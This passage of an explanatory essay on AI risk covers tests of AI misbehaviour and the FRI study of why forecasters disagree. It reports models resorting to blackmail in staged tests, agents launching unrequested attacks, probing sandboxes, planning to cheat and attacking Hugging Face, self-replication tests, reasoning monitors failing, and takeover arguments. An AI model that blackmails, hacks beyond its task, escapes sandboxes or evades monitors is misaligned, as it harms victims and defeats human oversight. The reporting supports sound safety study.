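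Outsiders also know less than they need to. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues and could remove non-public information from what they published, though the investigators said they had noted any other important removals. They weren't asked to examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations that would answer such questions and check whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes.

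### Whether more capable models are harder to control

Anthropic's staged tests showed no steady relationship between how advanced a model was and how often it misbehaved. Claude Sonnet 3.6 resorted to blackmail 87% of the time, its successor Sonnet 3.7 65% of the time, and Sonnet 4 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 misbehaved much more often than the older GPT-4o. Differences in training seem to have mattered at least as much as differences in ability.

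More recent evidence is less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared GPT-6 Astra before its release with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and ran both models in a simulation. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

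Astra's higher rate of completed attacks could reflect greater skill rather than more disobedience, since a model has to attempt an attack and then succeed. Suppose both models attempted one in 30% of runs. Astra would then have succeeded almost every time and GPT-5.6 Sol about one time in five, and the whole difference would come from skill. The explanation matters for future models, even though a real attack would harm its victim just as much either way. If skill explains the difference, developers would have to make each generation more obedient just to keep the danger constant.

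Giving agents more time to think may also make them harder to control. OpenAI found that the longer it allowed agents to work on ExploitGym, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes and join the message board. Persistence helps with difficult problems, but it also gives an agent more chances to find a way round the rules.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", slightly worse than the "very low" it gave Opus 5. These are a company's judgements about its own products, so the difference between two adjacent labels shouldn't carry much weight. But Anthropic had no commercial reason to choose the worse rating.

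Control also depends on people being able to see what agents are doing. Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack largely because the agents wrote out their reasoning, including their plans to cheat. OpenAI's new monitoring relies heavily on reading such reasoning, but the company has also reported that misbehaviour has become harder to detect from what a model writes. Even though the agents in the attack were unusually open about their reasoning, there was too much of it for people to read in full. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they expect that it made errors they never caught.

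## Why informed people still disagree

People who know the same arguments still give very different odds of disaster. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, brought 22 of them together to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism movement recommended these specialists.

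*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024; journal version in *Risk Analysis*, 2025), describes an eight-week debate between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited growing attention from governments and the public rather than anything a sceptic had said.

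The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left eight billion people living comfortably wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to think a takeover was somewhat more likely but a catastrophe in this sense was somewhat less likely.

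A looser definition would narrow the gap but not close it. FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so their medians don't show what experts in general believe. The sceptics came from a larger FRI tournament in 2022, where the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

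### What divided the two groups

In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. Both sides also thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, which many people find hard to believe. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%.

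The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed about what would happen next. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important jobs that still needed people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision. The concerned group put that chance at 4%.

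The two groups were furthest apart on whether AI would intentionally cause extinction. The concerned group's median probability of this happening by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptical group's was 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. So most of the disagreement is about what goals AI systems will have and what they will be able to do, and comparatively little is about people misusing them.

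These numbers reflected two different views of the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that humans are hard to kill off. The concerned group started from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often ended badly for less intelligent ones. A sceptic the study calls Blake told a concerned participant called Wesley that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". He didn't dismiss Wesley's individual points, but he doubted that events would follow anyone's scenario. Wesley agreed that events could unfold in many ways, but thought humans would survive in very few of them.

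Some of their written arguments were more technical. One sceptical essay on the forum objected to the usual story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. It pointed out that engineers routinely train systems to prefer modest solutions, so a realistic goal would be to make many paperclips in a limited time with limited resources. The reward would level off, and making a quadrillion paperclips would score worse than making a billion on schedule. Such a machine might steal, evade taxes or get workers killed, but it would have no reason to end the world.

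Wesley replied that a later result by Alexander Turner also covers agents with bounded rewards, including ones that settle for "good enough". A sceptic called Eve answered that power-seeking in Turner's sense was very different from killing everyone for one more paperclip. Wesley thought the difference between stealing and taking over might depend only on how powerful the system was. Eve's objection resembles Thorstad's, and I think it's fair as a point about the theorem. But Wesley is right that limiting the reward doesn't by itself limit the harm, because a machine can do enormous damage pursuing a modest target if people stand in its way.

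### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10. The median probability that at least one of these would happen was 40% in the concerned group and 30% in the sceptical group.

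| Median chance of at least one bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

On this evidence, many sceptics expect serious trouble from AI, but later and in milder forms than the concerned group does. They gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would make human life miserable by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. But the two groups agree less than they seem to. A participant who fears extinction in the 2040s and one who fears widespread misery in the 2600s can both answer "35%", yet they would want governments to do quite different things this year. Many participants also pointed out that nobody has a track record of predicting events centuries ahead.

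### How the form of the argument affects the number

Three sceptics named the same thing as their biggest disagreement with the concerned group. They thought a catastrophe would need a long chain of things to go wrong. Carlsmith's 2021 report shows how such a chain produces a low number. He gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

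| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
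| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of these six numbers is tiny, and four are above 50%, but their product is about 5%. The first two rows concern technology and money rather than danger, and someone who now considers them settled would get about 10% from Carlsmith's other four numbers.

A participant, Teshi, described the opposite way of reasoning. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiply their probabilities. Many concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and multiply those. Suppose survival requires that developers learn to align AI systems, that every leading company uses the method, and that governments stop anyone who won't. If each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 0.6³, or about 22%, and the risk is about 78%. A person might find every number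 in either list reasonable when reading that list alone, even though nobody can consistently believe both 5% and 78%.

One difficulty is that people struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. If alignment has turned out to be very hard and careful companies have deployed dangerous systems anyway, the world is already going worse than expected, so the later steps should look more likely. Yudkowsky calls failing to adjust for this the multiple-stage fallacy.

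When several steps could go wrong for the same reason, multiplying their separate probabilities can greatly underestimate the chance that they all go wrong. Suppose there are five steps, and we don't know whether we live in a hard world, where each has a 90% chance of going wrong, or an easy one, where each has a 10% chance. If the two worlds are equally likely, each step considered alone has a 50% chance of going wrong. Multiplying five 50% chances gives a 3% chance that all five go wrong, but the right answer is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵, which is about 30%.

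The same correction applies to people who think a single failure would be fatal. If they multiply five 50% chances of success, they get a 97% risk, but the right answer in this model is about 70%. Treating the steps as independent makes both sides too confident. The remaining gap, between 30% and 70%, depends on whether a disaster needs every step to fail or only one. Arithmetic can't settle that, because it depends on whether people could notice and correct a mistake.

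Estimating risk through a chain of premises doesn't have to yield a low probability. When reviewers of Carlsmith's report assigned their own probabilities to his premises, David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002% and Nate Soares at 77% or more. Carlsmith's chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, so the probability of other routes, such as gradual disempowerment without power-seeking, would have to be added to his total.

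### The burden of proof

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would keep living safely beside machines much cleverer than themselves.

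Each view has a supporting base rate. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 3,000 centuries. Given that record, a standard rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace puts our chance of dying out in the next century at roughly 1 in 3,000, or 0.03%, which is close to the sceptics' forecast. If we instead count the heaviest plant-eating mammals that met humans, the extinction rate is 81%. Neither figure deserves much trust, because the first comes from a time with no superhuman machines and the second from animals that, unlike us, couldn't pass laws.

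Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary argued about which side had the burden of proof. One commenter suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it had no choice. A sceptic can point out that nobody has ever built a superintelligent machine or a technology able to kill everyone, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen.

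Another commenter accepted this explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the excuse for making them. He took such an argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their good judgement as a strong sign that it wasn't good enough. He also suspected bias, since people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while the superforecasters would lose little by admitting a mistake.

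This is a serious challenge, but it gives superforecasters' views more weight on this subject than their record justifies. In one well-known comparison of their accuracy with other people's, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that anyone can accurately forecast technology 77 years ahead. The sceptics' view also requires progress to slow down before machines can do the last few human jobs, robots to lag behind, and societies to react in time.

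The burden of proof matters less for policy than for belief. Several sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high. One said governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

### Podcast guests and survey answers

FRI needed months of the participants' time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead looked for the sources of disagreement in existing public statements. They used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many guests from AI, into conclusions and the premises behind them. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root disagreements, those that wouldn't disappear if the pair settled some other point.

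About 40% of the roots were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could restrain bad ones. Another 26% were forecasts, such as how suddenly new abilities will arrive. Present facts made up 39% of the premises but 19% of the roots. Only 11% of the roots were about values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects abilities to develop gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy answers that extinction allows no second attempt.

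Koçak and colleagues describe the debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee.

Their data also allow a modest test of the idea that worried people build longer arguments. Across all the AI topics in the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. This difference is too small for a preference for longer arguments to explain much of the disagreement in this group.

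These results come from podcast guests, who aren't a fair sample of experts and may not say everything they think. Two human reviewers checked whether the models had extracted 200 of the arguments faithfully and had no reservations about 196, but sorting disagreements into types is a harder judgement.

Surveys cover more people but provide less detail about their reasons. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. The second outcome is part of the first and can't be more likely, so the wording must have affected the answers. The exact figures therefore mean little, but they do suggest that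 the typical AI researcher falls between FRI's two groups.

Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. Ignorance of the arguments may well explain some of the disagreement among AI researchers in general, though it explains little of the disagreement among people who spent two months studying those arguments.

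### What each side said would change its mind

FRI's participants proposed about 250 cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The best one for bringing the sceptical and concerned groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said it would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen.

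Even this question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, partly because a person's present forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later. People who are nearly certain must therefore expect to stay nearly certain. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can't give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise their forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

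Britain's AISI has tested parts of this ability. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, cover obtaining a model's weights, getting money and computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. That December, AISI reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

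These results don't yet answer the question, which is about all three abilities together, outside the laboratory. They also come from models much weaker than today's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 got hold of other people's servers and passwords, but many made little effort to keep themselves running.

The same attack probably did settle another of FRI's questions, which was whether a developer would try to disable a system that had cost at least $10 million after the system sought power. FRI counted autonomous hacking as seeking power. OpenAI shut down its research model after the attack. It hasn't said what the model cost, but $10 million would be cheap for a leading company's model. The concerned group had given this event a 30% chance by 2030, and the sceptics had given it 5%. But the median sceptic had also said the event would raise their forecast of catastrophe only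 to 0.2%.

Other evidence would change only one side's estimates. If experts chosen by the concerned team agreed on a solution to alignment in principle, the concerned median would fall to 2%, while the sceptical median wouldn't change. Sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop technologies capable of killing everybody. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned would lower theirs to 6%, but the typical sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

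People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. FRI twice asked the concerned group how likely catastrophe would be if there were two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The median forecast was 37% when participants spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Participants also disagreed about explosive economic growth, which ten thought would be a sign of greater danger. Eight thought it would be a sign of less, since it might show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

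### How the earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by 2025 and the experts about 9%, according to FRI, which scored the tournament's early questions that year. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests, the superforecasters by more.

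That weakens the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, at least when it comes to AI's abilities. It doesn't test their other assumptions, that robots and businesses will lag behind and that killing everyone is hard. FRI also found no link between people's accuracy on its short-term questions and how much long-term danger they predicted.

The concerned group has made doubtful forecasts too. In 2023 its median member gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The sceptics gave it 10%, and so far there is no such requirement. Most of the remaining questions resolve in 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much being right about 2030 should increase confidence in anyone's forecast for 2100.
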